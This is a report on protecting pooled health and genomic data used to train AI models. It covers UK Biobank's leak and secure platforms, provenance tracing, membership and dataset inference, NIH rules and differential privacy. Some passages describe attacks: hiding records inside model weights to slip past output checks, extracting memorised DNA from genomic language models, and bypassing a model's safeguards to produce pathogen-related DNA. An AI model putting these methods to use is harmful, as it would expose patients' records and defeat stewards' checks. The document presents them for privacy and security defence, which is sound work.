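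On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but government and the health bodies had yet to approve it, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. The platform was still closed when Caixin published on 13 November. On 26 November the University of Manchester announced its December briefing on the staged reopening, but did not say which projects were back or whether they could take out results.

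Other parts of the service will take longer to recover. Researchers whose applications were under review in April must reapply, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the likely date for the next data release.

| Part of the service | Position in early December 2026 |
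|---|---|
| Analysis on the platform | Reopening in stages, for institutions that have met their obligations |
| Taking out results | Not possible in the first stage; UK Biobank planned to start limited manual checks before the end of the year |
| Automated output checks | Planned for 2027 |
| New applications | Planned to resume in late 2026 |
| New data | Paused, probably until the first half of 2027 |
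| Copies that projects downloaded earlier | Still outside the platform; the last of these projects should end by April 2027 |

### Checking files at scale

UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It used the figure to argue for automated checks and gave no breakdown, so the estimate may be too high. If each person cost £50,000 a year, the staff would cost at least £4 million every year, equal to a fifth of Wellcome's grant for the platform. This explains why UK Biobank planned to limit how much researchers can take out while people check the files.

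The automated system has two parts, according to UK Biobank's tender notice, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026). One part scans a file for sensitive information and helps rate it red (fail), amber (unclear) or green (pass). The other scores the researcher's credibility from their record with UK Biobank, and that score determines how staff review the amber files.

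Scoring researchers saves staff time, because a team with a clean record probably needs less scrutiny than a new one. But the score belongs to an account, so someone who uses a respected colleague's login also gets that colleague's score. A steward that copies this design should block any file that contains participants' records, however good the score.

The timetable is also uncertain. Collins told researchers to expect the automated system by early 2027, but the Oversight Committee's detailed schedule has the decision software ready between April and June. UK Biobank also plans to replace the whole platform in 2028, so the automated system may have to be moved about a year after it starts running.

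### The July 2026 guidance

The UK government published its guidance on human genomic data on 2 July, ten weeks after the closure. It covers decisions about who gets access, how approved users should reach the data (including the existing rules on cyber security and staff vetting), and what holders should consider when someone applies from abroad.

The HRA, which coordinates the governance of health research, welcomed the guidance's reliance on secure data environments (the government's term for secure research environments). It also stressed that output checks are only part of the protection and that the organisation responsible for a study must still oversee how its researchers use the data.

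The guidance makes confinement the expected practice for major British genetic collections but doesn't create new offences. It is also about genomes, and UK Biobank already confined its full genome sequences. At least two of the three marketplace listings offered tables of health information, which a rule limited to genetic data would not have covered. A pool with several kinds of records should therefore confine all of them.

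### Why a trained model is a difficult output

Secure research environments suit studies that end in a few tables and charts. They are less suited to training large models, partly because of the computing required. Meta reported using up to 16,000 specialised processors to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. UK Biobank has said that in 2024 its platform could not support some kinds of image analysis and other very large computing jobs. A steward could let a developer train on the developer's own cluster under agreed security controls, but would then have to trust the developer to run those controls.

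The second problem is that the file that comes out is hard to check. A checker can read a table of 40 patients, but a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. At two bytes per number, a model with 37 billion weights fills 74 gigabytes, while a table with 100 measurements for each of 500,000 people fills 0.1 gigabytes. A dishonest user could therefore hide the entire table in less than 0.2% of the weights file, and the model might still work normally.

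A model can memorise records and leak them even if its developer is honest. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" of this and wants an urgent review. The automated check is unlikely to detect memorised records, because the tender notice describes software that looks for participants' records and identifying details, and a weights file contains neither in readable form.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes keeping the model inside, as UK LLC's policy already required in May 2026. Researchers would build and test it there, then release only what they learned, such as which patients benefit most from a drug. A checker can read a finding like that, and other doctors can challenge it.

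Keeping the data in place and releasing only results works well when the aim is knowledge. But other hospitals could use the heart pool's risk model only if the steward let them submit patients' details online, as researchers submit data to an imputation server. The steward would then need staff, computers and insurance to run a medical service, and the hospitals would have to trust it with their patients' data.

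Keeping a model inside a secure environment gives the steward time to correct a mistake. Foresight, a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England, was still inside NHS England's secure environment when the project was paused. According to medConfidential, the team had not yet asked to take anything out. NHS England could therefore decide what should happen to the model, which it could not have done if the team had already put it online.

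### Training without gathering the records

Some developers avoid a central pool altogether. In federated training, each hospital keeps its records and trains a copy of the same model on its own computers. It sends the changed weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. The average usually gives more influence to hospitals with more records:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

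Here wᵢ is a weight after training at hospital i, and nᵢ is the number of records there. Suppose the heart pool's three hospitals have 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 records, and training gives one weight the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51. The coordinator repeats this for every weight in each round.

Federated training can come close to training on pooled data. In *Federated learning in medicine* (2020), Sheller, Edwards and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans from ten institutions. It reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on all the scans together. But this was a single well-defined task, and specialists had already put the scans into a common format. Hospitals that record heart failure in different ways would have to agree on definitions first, and nobody could look at all the records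 to find errors.

Federated training also doesn't remove the need for output checks. In each round, every hospital sends out new weights, and Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from such updates. Hospitals can encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only the average, which helps protect each hospital. But the finished model still reflects records from every hospital, and someone has to decide whether to release it.

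FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, needs much less coordination because the hospitals never have to train at the same time or exchange updates. Each hospital starts with the same public model, freezes it, adds a new module beside it and trains only that module on its own records. The developer then joins the modules together, and a component called a router selects which of them handle each piece of text.

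The developers tested versions with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained modules to the public model raised its average score by 41%. The combined model also beat a standard model of the same general type that was trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computing. On this evidence, separate training need not make a model worse.

The test used seven collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private data. These collections differ in obvious ways, which makes routing easy. Heart records from three hospitals are much more alike, and three modules, each trained on one hospital's records, might add less than a single module trained on all of them. Each hospital would also need enough computing power to train its own module.

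Unlike federated training, FlexOlmo lets a developer remove one hospital's contribution later. That helps if a hospital leaves the pool, but not if one patient withdraws, since the hospital would have to retrain its module without that patient's record.

### What researchers lose

In 2024, well before the breach, medical imaging researchers abroad complained that UK Biobank's platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank gave them exemptions to keep downloading, and by 2026 about 200 institutions had one. The exemptions kept the research going but left more copies outside UK Biobank's control, so a steward that wants to confine its data should provide the tools before it ends downloads.

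The closure then stopped work for everyone who depended on the platform. Researchers reported missed thesis deadlines and threatened conference papers and funding milestones, and many were frustrated that they couldn't get a reopening date. UK Biobank found that those who wrote in mostly accepted the need to close. Only 97 of nearly 1,300 queries up to 7 May were about the incident, but at that point researchers still expected a short interruption.

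In *A message for researchers*, Collins acknowledged the disruption and promised to extend projects and computing credits at no cost. UK Biobank also waived storage charges and covered the cost of the analyses it had cut off. It later set the extension at six months, but by mid-November the closure had lasted nearly seven months. An extension also can't make up for a missed conference or pay a researcher whose contract has ended.

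The closure also did the most harm to teams that had moved to the platform, as UK Biobank wanted, because they lost access. About 1,200 projects could carry on working with copies they had downloaded before the rules changed. If confining data makes access to it less reliable than keeping a copy, researchers have a good reason to resist confinement.

Much of this loss was probably avoidable. In September one researcher asked whether people could at least continue their analyses on the platform if they couldn't download data. The first stage of the reopening plan is essentially that arrangement. If UK Biobank had been able to stop all exports in April while leaving the workspaces running, it might have contained the leak without stopping the research. It would still have needed approval from the government, which had asked for the full suspension.

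Depending on a single platform also has commercial risks. UK Biobank's platform runs on software from one American company. Their contract lasts six years, and UK Biobank has negotiated to extend it by up to two more. The cloud provider donates credits for data storage. If either company raised its prices or withdrew, UK Biobank could not quickly move petabytes of data and thousands of workspaces elsewhere.

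Stewards can reduce this risk by linking their environments. PHG Foundation's *The federation of trusted research environments for genomics and health* (2024) describes a British project in which researchers ran an analysis across more than one environment. The project combined the anonymous results in a secure area and checked them before release. If one steward in such a network closed its platform, researchers would lose access to its records but could still use the other stewards' records.

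Keeping hospital records in place is still worth the drawbacks. UK Biobank could shut off thousands of workspaces within hours, but it is still asking institutions to confirm that they have deleted old downloads.

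## Tracing where data came from and where it went

A secure research environment can't recall copies that researchers downloaded before it opened, or reveal which models they trained on those copies, so a steward has to trace both afterwards. In 2026 UK Biobank could match most of the leaked data it examined to particular projects, because it gives participants different ID numbers in each project. Investigators can rarely show that a developer trained a model on one particular record. Written documentation would often establish where a copy came from and whether a model was trained on it, but it is usually missing.

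### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record shows where data came from, on what terms, and what people did to it. A usable record in the heart pool would have five entries.

| Entry | What the charity writes down | What it helps to settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which hospital supplied the file, when, and the file's digital fingerprint | Whether a disputed file is the one the hospital supplied |
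| Terms | The patient's consent code, with the full text of the form and the agreement | What a user may do with the record |
| Changes | Each merge, correction and conversion, with the version before and after | Which sources a merged file contains |
| Recipients | Who received which version, and on what date | Whose copy leaked |
| Models | Which models each user trained, and on which version | Which models a withdrawal or breach affects |

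A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same code, but changing a single blood pressure reading changes the code. A fingerprint can therefore confirm that a file is an exact copy, but it can't be used to recognise an edited copy.

The record needs the full text of the licence terms, not just the licence's name. Even permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with a work, require them to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 datasets and models with permissive labels from major organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only seven had both the text and the notice.

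Records are also missing because nobody has to write them. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have filled in Hugging Face's optional field for training datasets for only 7.1% of the models there. About 65% of the models and 75% of the datasets have no recognisable licence label. Ordinary software is easier to audit because a program's build files name its components, so a tool can look up each component's licence. A model's weights don't contain a list of the datasets used to train it.

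### Licences that change along the way

In 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, published the best-known early audit of dataset licence labels. It covered more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and the licences they did list were often wrong. The auditors cut the share without a licence to about 30% by checking the original releases, so most of the missing licences existed but had been lost when people copied the data to another site. The correct licence was often stricter than the one listed.

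Later studies also examined the licences of models and applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application. The 2026 study traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

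Where the dataset, model and application all had a licence, permissive licences survived to the application 95.1% of the time. Share-alike licences survived in 4.7% of these chains, and no other type with substantial obligations reached 7%. RAIL and other licences written for AI passed from dataset to model 56% of the time, but from model to application only 4%. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it were not labelled with it.

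These figures overstate how carefully people treat permissive licences, because most developers choose a permissive label anyway and it often matches the dataset's by coincidence. The study also compared labels rather than legal duties, and could only follow models whose developers declared their data. Still, the pattern is a problem for a steward that relies on a licence to communicate its conditions to strangers, who will probably never see it.

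The losses are concentrated. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was built on data without one. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, alone led to 1,709 applications. Correcting the records of a few popular datasets would therefore help thousands of developers. Jewitt and colleagues also advise model publishers to list each training dataset's licence beside the model's own. The heart charity could make this a condition of access at almost no cost.

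### What the EU makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

A developer must give the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video, and describe what came from public datasets, private datasets, web scraping, its own users and other AI models. It must name the largest public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped material, normally the top 10%. It must also explain how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

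The template requires much less detail about private data. A developer has to say whether it licensed data from rights-holders but doesn't have to name the datasets. It can describe other private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public. It doesn't have to list individual works or give the terms attached to each source. A developer could train a general assistant on the heart pool and publish a complete summary in which the hospitals wouldn't recognise their records. The medical software company wouldn't have to publish a summary, because a model that only estimates the risk of heart failure isn't general-purpose.

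### Whose copy leaked

UK Biobank gives every approved project its own set of random participant numbers. A UK Biobank guidance note (2012) gives the example of a Mr Smith, who has one number in one project's data and an unrelated number in another's. The separate numbers were meant to stop two teams from combining their records on him without permission, but they can also reveal which project a leaked table came from.

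The numbers have seven digits and usually fall between 1,000,000 and 6,000,000, according to *Data structure*, a guide from DNAnexus, whose software runs the platform. They appear in the tables, in the names of files about a single person and in the headers of some genetic files.

A single number proves little. With about 500,000 participants and 5 million possible numbers, any number from one project has roughly a one in ten chance of also appearing in another. If the numbers are random, the chance that k leaked numbers all appear in a given unrelated project is about

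(1/10)ᵏ

Among more than 4,000 projects, about four unrelated ones would match three leaked numbers by chance. With ten numbers, the chance of any false match is about 1 in 2.5 million. A screenshot of ten rows is therefore enough to identify a project, and UK Biobank can also compare the health details in each row with its own records.

UK Biobank used this method after an anonymous researcher reported the first marketplace listing in April 2026. Staff posed as buyers, and the seller sent them screenshots. Analysts traced the screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. Another listing gave too little detail to trace, so a monitoring firm obtained an extract of the data, which matched a project at Tongji Hospital.

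The remaining listing included a screenshot of participant numbers that belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital as a collaborator. The project's lead researcher got details of the dataset from the seller and told UK Biobank that it wasn't the one the team had received. UK Biobank then analysed a copy and found that it matched a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

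By June, nobody had explained how numbers from the Beijing project ended up in an advertisement for the Shanghai project's data. The seller might have had data from both projects, or might have taken the screenshot from somebody else. UK Biobank had already banned the two hospitals in the Beijing project, and said it might reconsider when the investigation ended. A steward should ask for a sample of the data before blaming anyone, because a screenshot shows only that someone once had those rows on a screen.

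Even a perfect match identifies only a project, not a person, because all the institutions on a project share the same ID numbers. The Shanghai project had four institutions. UK Biobank learned about the borrowed logins from the hospitals and couldn't independently verify their account. A steward could give each institution its own numbers, but collaborators would then need a conversion table to combine their work.

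A seller can also delete the numbers or replace them. UK Biobank might still narrow the search, because each project receives only the types of data it applied for. But many projects receive similar types. In late April an informant sent UK Biobank a dataset allegedly connected to a Chinese data-analysis training company, and the analysts couldn't conclusively link it to any project.

These measures help only once the steward learns of the leak. UK Biobank searches GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day. A quick scan checks current and past versions of files for participant numbers, and AI agents then judge whether a suspicious file contains real records. But these searches and UK Biobank's other monitoring missed the marketplace listings, where the data itself wasn't on public view. Luc Rocher, an Oxford researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight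 Committee report into data security*, thinks it is already too late to audit who has downloaded the data that leaked online.

### Watermarks, decoys and signed logs

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the data, so it can survive the loss of an identifier column. In DNA, for example, several three-letter "words" code for the same building block of a protein. A steward can swap one for another in a different pattern for each user without changing the protein. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends watermarks for sensitive biological data but warns that editing can destroy them. It also recommends making them hard to forge, since a thief could otherwise plant one to frame another user.

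Watermarks are riskier in medical records. The heart charity could change the last digit of some blood pressure readings differently in each user's copy, but this would add errors to data that doctors may rely on. Two users who compared their copies could also find the altered values and remove them.

Decoys are fake records that no honest project should need. Someone who opens one may be copying everything, so the steward gets an early warning. But an honest researcher analysing the whole heart pool would open the decoys too, and the fake patients would end up in the results. Decoys therefore suit archives where people normally look up a few files at a time.

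A signed log records who opened or changed which file and when, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. It covers activity on the steward's own machines, but only if every tool there writes to it. After the listings appeared, UK Biobank obtained platform logs going back to mid-2024 but warned that they might be incomplete. Even a complete log would have shown only the registered researchers' accounts, not the colleagues who borrowed them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that logging must be paired with institutional responsibility for what happens to the data later. The borrowed logins support this, since only the hospitals could find out who had used them.

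### Whether a model's training data included one record

If the charity suspects that a company trained a model on the heart pool without permission, it can ask for the company's training logs. If the company refuses, the charity may have to run its own test on the model. One such test, membership inference, checks whether a particular record was in the training data. Training on a document usually makes a model assign it a higher probability, and the test relies on this.

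For a language model, a common measure is L(d), the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token in document d. A high score alone is weak evidence, because a standard consent form is predictable whether or not it was in the training data. A better test compares the suspect model with a reference model whose training data didn't include the document:

R(d) = L(d) for the suspect model − L(d) for the reference model

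The tester flags the document if R(d) is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more training documents but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of other documents that the test wrongly flags. Researchers therefore measure how many training documents a test catches at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually well-controlled experiment. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer has published its data and methods. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, choosing between the two by coin flip. The reference was the original model, trained on the same data without the insertions, which is a closer match than a real investigator would ever have.

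For new documents inserted once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. That was too little to identify most documents, because scores varied widely for other reasons. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. A version that adjusted for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

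The results depended heavily on the type of document. With a separate threshold for each type, the basic test detected 52% of short posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. The test detected about 79% of those that appeared eight times, although this estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

These rates come from one small language model, so they don't transfer directly to a model that estimates heart risk. A medical model trained repeatedly on the same few thousand patients might be easier to test. Methods are also improving, and *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports identifying over 25% more training records than strong rival methods at low false-positive rates. But a relative gain of that size would raise a 3.8% detection rate only to about 5%.

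Better statistics can't remove the ambiguity that copies create. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a positive result may mean only that the training data included a record very similar to the one tested. The company could have lawfully bought another copy of the same ECG from the patient's hospital, and the test would give much the same result.

Tracing data also conflicts with privacy. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that if a developer trained a model only on records of people with HIV, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. A common defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training to hide each record's influence. A steward that requires it protects patients but makes it harder to prove that their records were misused.

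### Whether a model's training data included a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records. Suppose the charity has N pairs of similar heart records. One record in each pair, aᵢ, was in the copy that the company received, and the other, bᵢ, never left the charity. For each pair, the charity calculates

Dᵢ = R(aᵢ) − R(bᵢ)

If the company didn't train on the pool, these differences should average about zero. The test statistic is

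t = average of D / (s / √N)

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary. In the OLMo experiment, the average was 0.0221 and the standard deviation 0.0309. With 13 pairs, t would be about 2.6. The usual cut-off for a 5% false-positive rate is about 1.8 with that many pairs. Because samples vary, 13 pairs would pass the cut-off about 80% of the time.

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the reference model. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, but 87 with an earlier version of the suspect model. The charity would probably have no close reference for a company's private model, so it might need far more records.

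The comparison records matter even more. Inserting many scientific papers into the training data made the model assign higher probability to other papers too, including ones it wasn't trained on. When the researchers compared 13 of these unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified them as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from comparing different kinds of text.

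A steward can avoid the problem more easily than an author whose books are already on sale. Before releasing the pool, it can randomly choose some records to withhold from every user, so that the withheld and released records differ only by chance. Researchers lose the use of the withheld records, and the method fails if the hospitals share them elsewhere.

*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) presents a version of the test that needs less access to the model, using only the words it produces and not their probabilities. The tester trains the model further on part of the suspect dataset and checks whether its answers change more than they do after training on unfamiliar data. The method performed well at a 5% false-positive rate, but the tester must still be able to train the model.

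A dishonest company can also make detection harder. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) becomes unreliable if the company uses less than half of the dataset. Changing the data's format may also weaken detection. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers but tested with the text of the PDFs, the effect fell to about a third.

### Planting marker text

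A steward can also prepare evidence in advance by planting text that exists nowhere else, a simpler version of the hidden pairs that Chan and colleagues proposed. The steward generates 1,000 random sentences in the same style, picks one at random, and adds it to the data. Later, it checks which of the 1,000 sentences gets the highest probability from the suspect model. If the company never used the data, the planted sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This false-positive rate doesn't depend on finding similar documents or a good reference model.

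It is hard to get a model to retain a planted sentence. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted text in the training data of a language model with 1.3 billion weights (*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, 2024). Even medium-length sentences repeated 100 times left no detectable trace. When longer passages were repeated 1,000 times, the test ranked a planted passage above an unplanted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers routinely remove repeated text before training, which would also remove most of these markers.

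In the heart pool, the charity could hide markers in doctors' free-text notes, but a model trained only on ECG measurements would never process them. Fake ECGs might work, but they would have the same drawback as decoys.

### Ten guilty models in a thousand

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models used the pool without permission. The steward tests all 1,000 with a test that detects half of the unauthorized users and has a 1% false-positive rate. The test flags 5 of the 10 models that used the pool without permission and about 10 of the other 990, so a flagged model is about twice as likely to be a false positive as a true positive.

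In general, if p is the share of models that used the pool, the share of flagged models that are guilty is

(p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

| What the steward tests | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models, 10 of them guilty, with a 1% false-positive rate | 5 | About 10 | 34% |
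| The same models, with a 0.1% false-positive rate | 5 | About 1 | 83% |
| 20 models already under suspicion, 10 of them guilty, with a 1% false-positive rate | 5 | 0.1 | 98% |

Even if a test is wrong only 1% of the time, a steward that relies on it alone may accuse an innocent company. The steward has to weigh the result with other evidence, such as whether the company ever had access to the pool. The register of approved users helps because it lets the steward first test the companies that received the data.

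Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt could fail for a different reason than the first. For example, a company that lawfully bought similar hospital records might be wrongly flagged every time.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of flagged items that were flagged wrongly, instead of the share of non-training items that get flagged. This is closer to what a court would want to know, but when the test is applied to single documents, very few can be flagged. Banaei and colleagues set a similar limit of 5% on a pool in which half the documents had been in the training data. Their basic test identified none of the 4,832 training documents, and the improved one identified about 54.

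For single records, a positive result is a reason to investigate. UK Biobank's 2022 agreement requires grounds to believe that a serious incident has occurred before an audit, and a positive result might provide them. The auditors could then look for the records on the company's machines and check its training logs.

Tests of whole collections could become much stronger evidence, but the figure of 13 pairs assumes a 5% false-positive rate, which is too high for screening. It would flag about 50 of the 990 models that were not trained on the collection. If the effect were as large as in the OLMo experiment, around 50 pairs would allow a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 while still catching about 80% of the models that were. The steward would then expect to flag 8 models correctly and 0.1 wrongly. This holds only if the comparison records are truly like the released ones, so a steward that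 may need proof later should set comparison records aside at random before it releases anything.

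## Restrictions on trained models, and recalling data after training

Proof that a company trained a model on the heart pool is of little use to the steward unless the pool's conditions also apply to the model. The law on derivatives is unsettled, so whether they apply depends mostly on how the data agreement classifies a model. UK Biobank classifies a model's weights as the researcher's results and restricts only models that could reveal participants' records. NIH classifies some models as data.

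### NIH's rule on generative models

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice issued on 28 March, covers generative models that approved users train on controlled-access human genomic data. Generative models produce new material, such as text or DNA sequences. NIH considers these models and their weights "Data Derivatives", so the existing limits on sharing and retention in its data agreement apply to them. Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but they can share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must delete it when the project closes. They also may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

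The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on whether a particular model has memorised anything. But it also prevents other scientists from checking a published result by running the model, and a hospital without approved access from using it on patients. Researchers can postpone the deletion, since the National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* says they may renew an expiring project to keep using its models. The notice covers only generative models, so it doesn't settle the status of a model like the heart pool's, which predicts a risk score from a patient's details.

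NIH called the rule a pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which was open for comment from 30 May to 16 July. It asked how serious the risk of leaks is, which privacy technologies reduce it, and what else might help. NIH said it might post the responses after reviewing them. They are now included in its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, so the review has probably finished.

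The promised guidance does not appear to have been issued, and NIH's draft access policy of December 2025 has no rule for generative models. AMIA warned in its comments on the draft that requirements duplicating existing US health privacy law could add administrative work without improving security. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed the draft as under consideration in late November 2026. The temporary pause has therefore lasted more than 20 months.

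### Getting training data back out of a model

NIH imposed the pause because generative models may memorise and leak training data. Researchers measured this in 2026 for genomic models, which learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text.

In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Evo 2, a model trained on a collection of more than 8.8 trillion letters of public DNA, using only its outputs, as an outsider would. They prompted it with 300 or 500 letters from a known sequence and had it generate the next 5,000, up to 30 times. If at least eight continuations were nearly identical, they took this as a sign that the model might be reproducing memorized training data. They then searched for those continuations in a part of the training data that had not supplied the prompts.

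About 2.7 million continuations yielded 888 groups of near-identical sequences, and 85 of these groups matched at least 500 letters of training data. The longest match was 5,000 letters, the full length of a continuation. But related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a match doesn't prove memorisation. When Mao and colleagues discarded repetitive sequences and required a match to a single training record, 22 matches remained, from 14 separate regions of DNA. Only four of the 22 remained after they also excluded sequences with a close relative (98% identical) in the collection that supplied the prompts.

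Leaks were therefore rare, and finding them took a great deal of computing. The DNA also came from plasmids (small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria) and from viruses that infect bacteria, not from patients. The low rate is weak reassurance for a hospital that adapts an existing model to a few thousand of its own records, because models tend to memorise more when they train repeatedly on a small dataset.

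Nemecek, Li and colleagues tested that situation in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026). They planted 100 random strings of 64 letters among 1,000 DNA sequences, trained four models on the mixture, and checked whether each model could complete a planted string from its opening letters. Because the strings were random, knowledge of biology wouldn't help a model complete them. Some strings appeared once in the training data and others up to 20 times.

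| Model | Planted strings completed |
|---|---|
| Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2 | All of them on real DNA, even those planted once |
| A small model built for the test | About a tenth of those planted once, and 88–100% of those planted 20 times |
| HyenaDNA | 18–40% of those planted 20 times |
| DNABERT-2 | About 12–15%, however often they appeared |

The result for Evo is surprising because the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the model, which might have been expected to limit memorisation. DNABERT-2 looks much safer, but it had retained something about the planted strings, since it assigned them a far higher probability than unfamiliar DNA. A steward that only tried to extract records would have missed this.

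The experiment probably overstates the danger for an ordinary data pool, because Nemecek and colleagues planted 900 strings (counting repeats), nearly as many as there were real sequences. But a leak of human DNA does unusual damage. A few hundred genetic variants can identify a person. People can't replace their genome after a leak, and relatives who never joined the study share much of it.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee fears that someone could prompt health records out of a model in the same way, but it gave no measurements. It complained that research on re-identifying participants lacks hard evidence, and recommended that UK Biobank and other research resources commission outside studies of the risk and of possible protections, including differential privacy. Until those studies are done, developers have to judge their own models without that evidence.

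### Differential privacy and its costs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

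In the heart pool, this means including the 58-year-old patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The definition also limits what membership inference can detect. If a test flags 1% of records that weren't in the training data, it can flag at most about e^ε × 1% of the records that were.

| ε | e^ε | Most training records a test could detect at a 1% false-positive rate |
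|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Nearly all |

In the last row, where ε = 8, the mathematics no longer rules out a successful test, though that doesn't mean a test would succeed. A developer that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has promised very little.

To train a model this way, the developer caps how far any single record can shift the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide a shift of that size. Abadi, Chu and colleagues introduced the method for modern neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). The noise makes the model less accurate. Theirs sorted small photographs into ten categories with 73% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without the noise.

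Private training still makes language models much less useful. VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2, and Google detected no memorisation in it. But Google judged that private training of this kind produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. In medicine, patients with rare conditions would probably lose the most. If only five patients in the heart pool have a certain defect, a procedure that hides each patient's influence can't learn much from them.

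Differential privacy protects only what the developer counts as one record. If a patient has five ECGs in the pool and the developer protects each ECG at ε = 1, the patient is protected only at ε = 5, which means that including the patient's data can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 148. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work in which the DNA that relatives share also weakened guarantees designed for unrelated records. A steward that requires differential privacy should therefore set ε and say that it applies to each patient, not each file.

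### A private model can still be dangerous

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one record but lets it learn patterns common to many records, and those patterns can give it dangerous abilities. For example, a model trained with a small ε on a pool of 50,000 measurements of how mutations affect a virus's spread would reveal almost nothing about any single measurement, yet it might predict which new mutations would make the virus spread faster. The measurements aren't about people, so the model could pass every privacy test and still be unsafe to release.

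Conversely, a heart model that reproduces ten patients' ECGs breaches their privacy but doesn't help anyone cause mass harm. A steward concerned about both risks needs separate tests, one that tries to extract records and another that measures what the model enables people to do. Mao and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their attack with studies of whether users can bypass a genomic model's safeguards and make it produce DNA related to pathogens.

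NIH's pause keeps models from the public regardless of the type of risk they pose, but NIH justified it only on privacy grounds. If a new privacy technique satisfied NIH, the agency could lift the pause without anyone having tested what the models can do. That may be a minor issue for human genomes, but a steward who adopted the rule for a pool of virus data would need to add a separate condition about dangerous abilities or leave out the most dangerous records before training.

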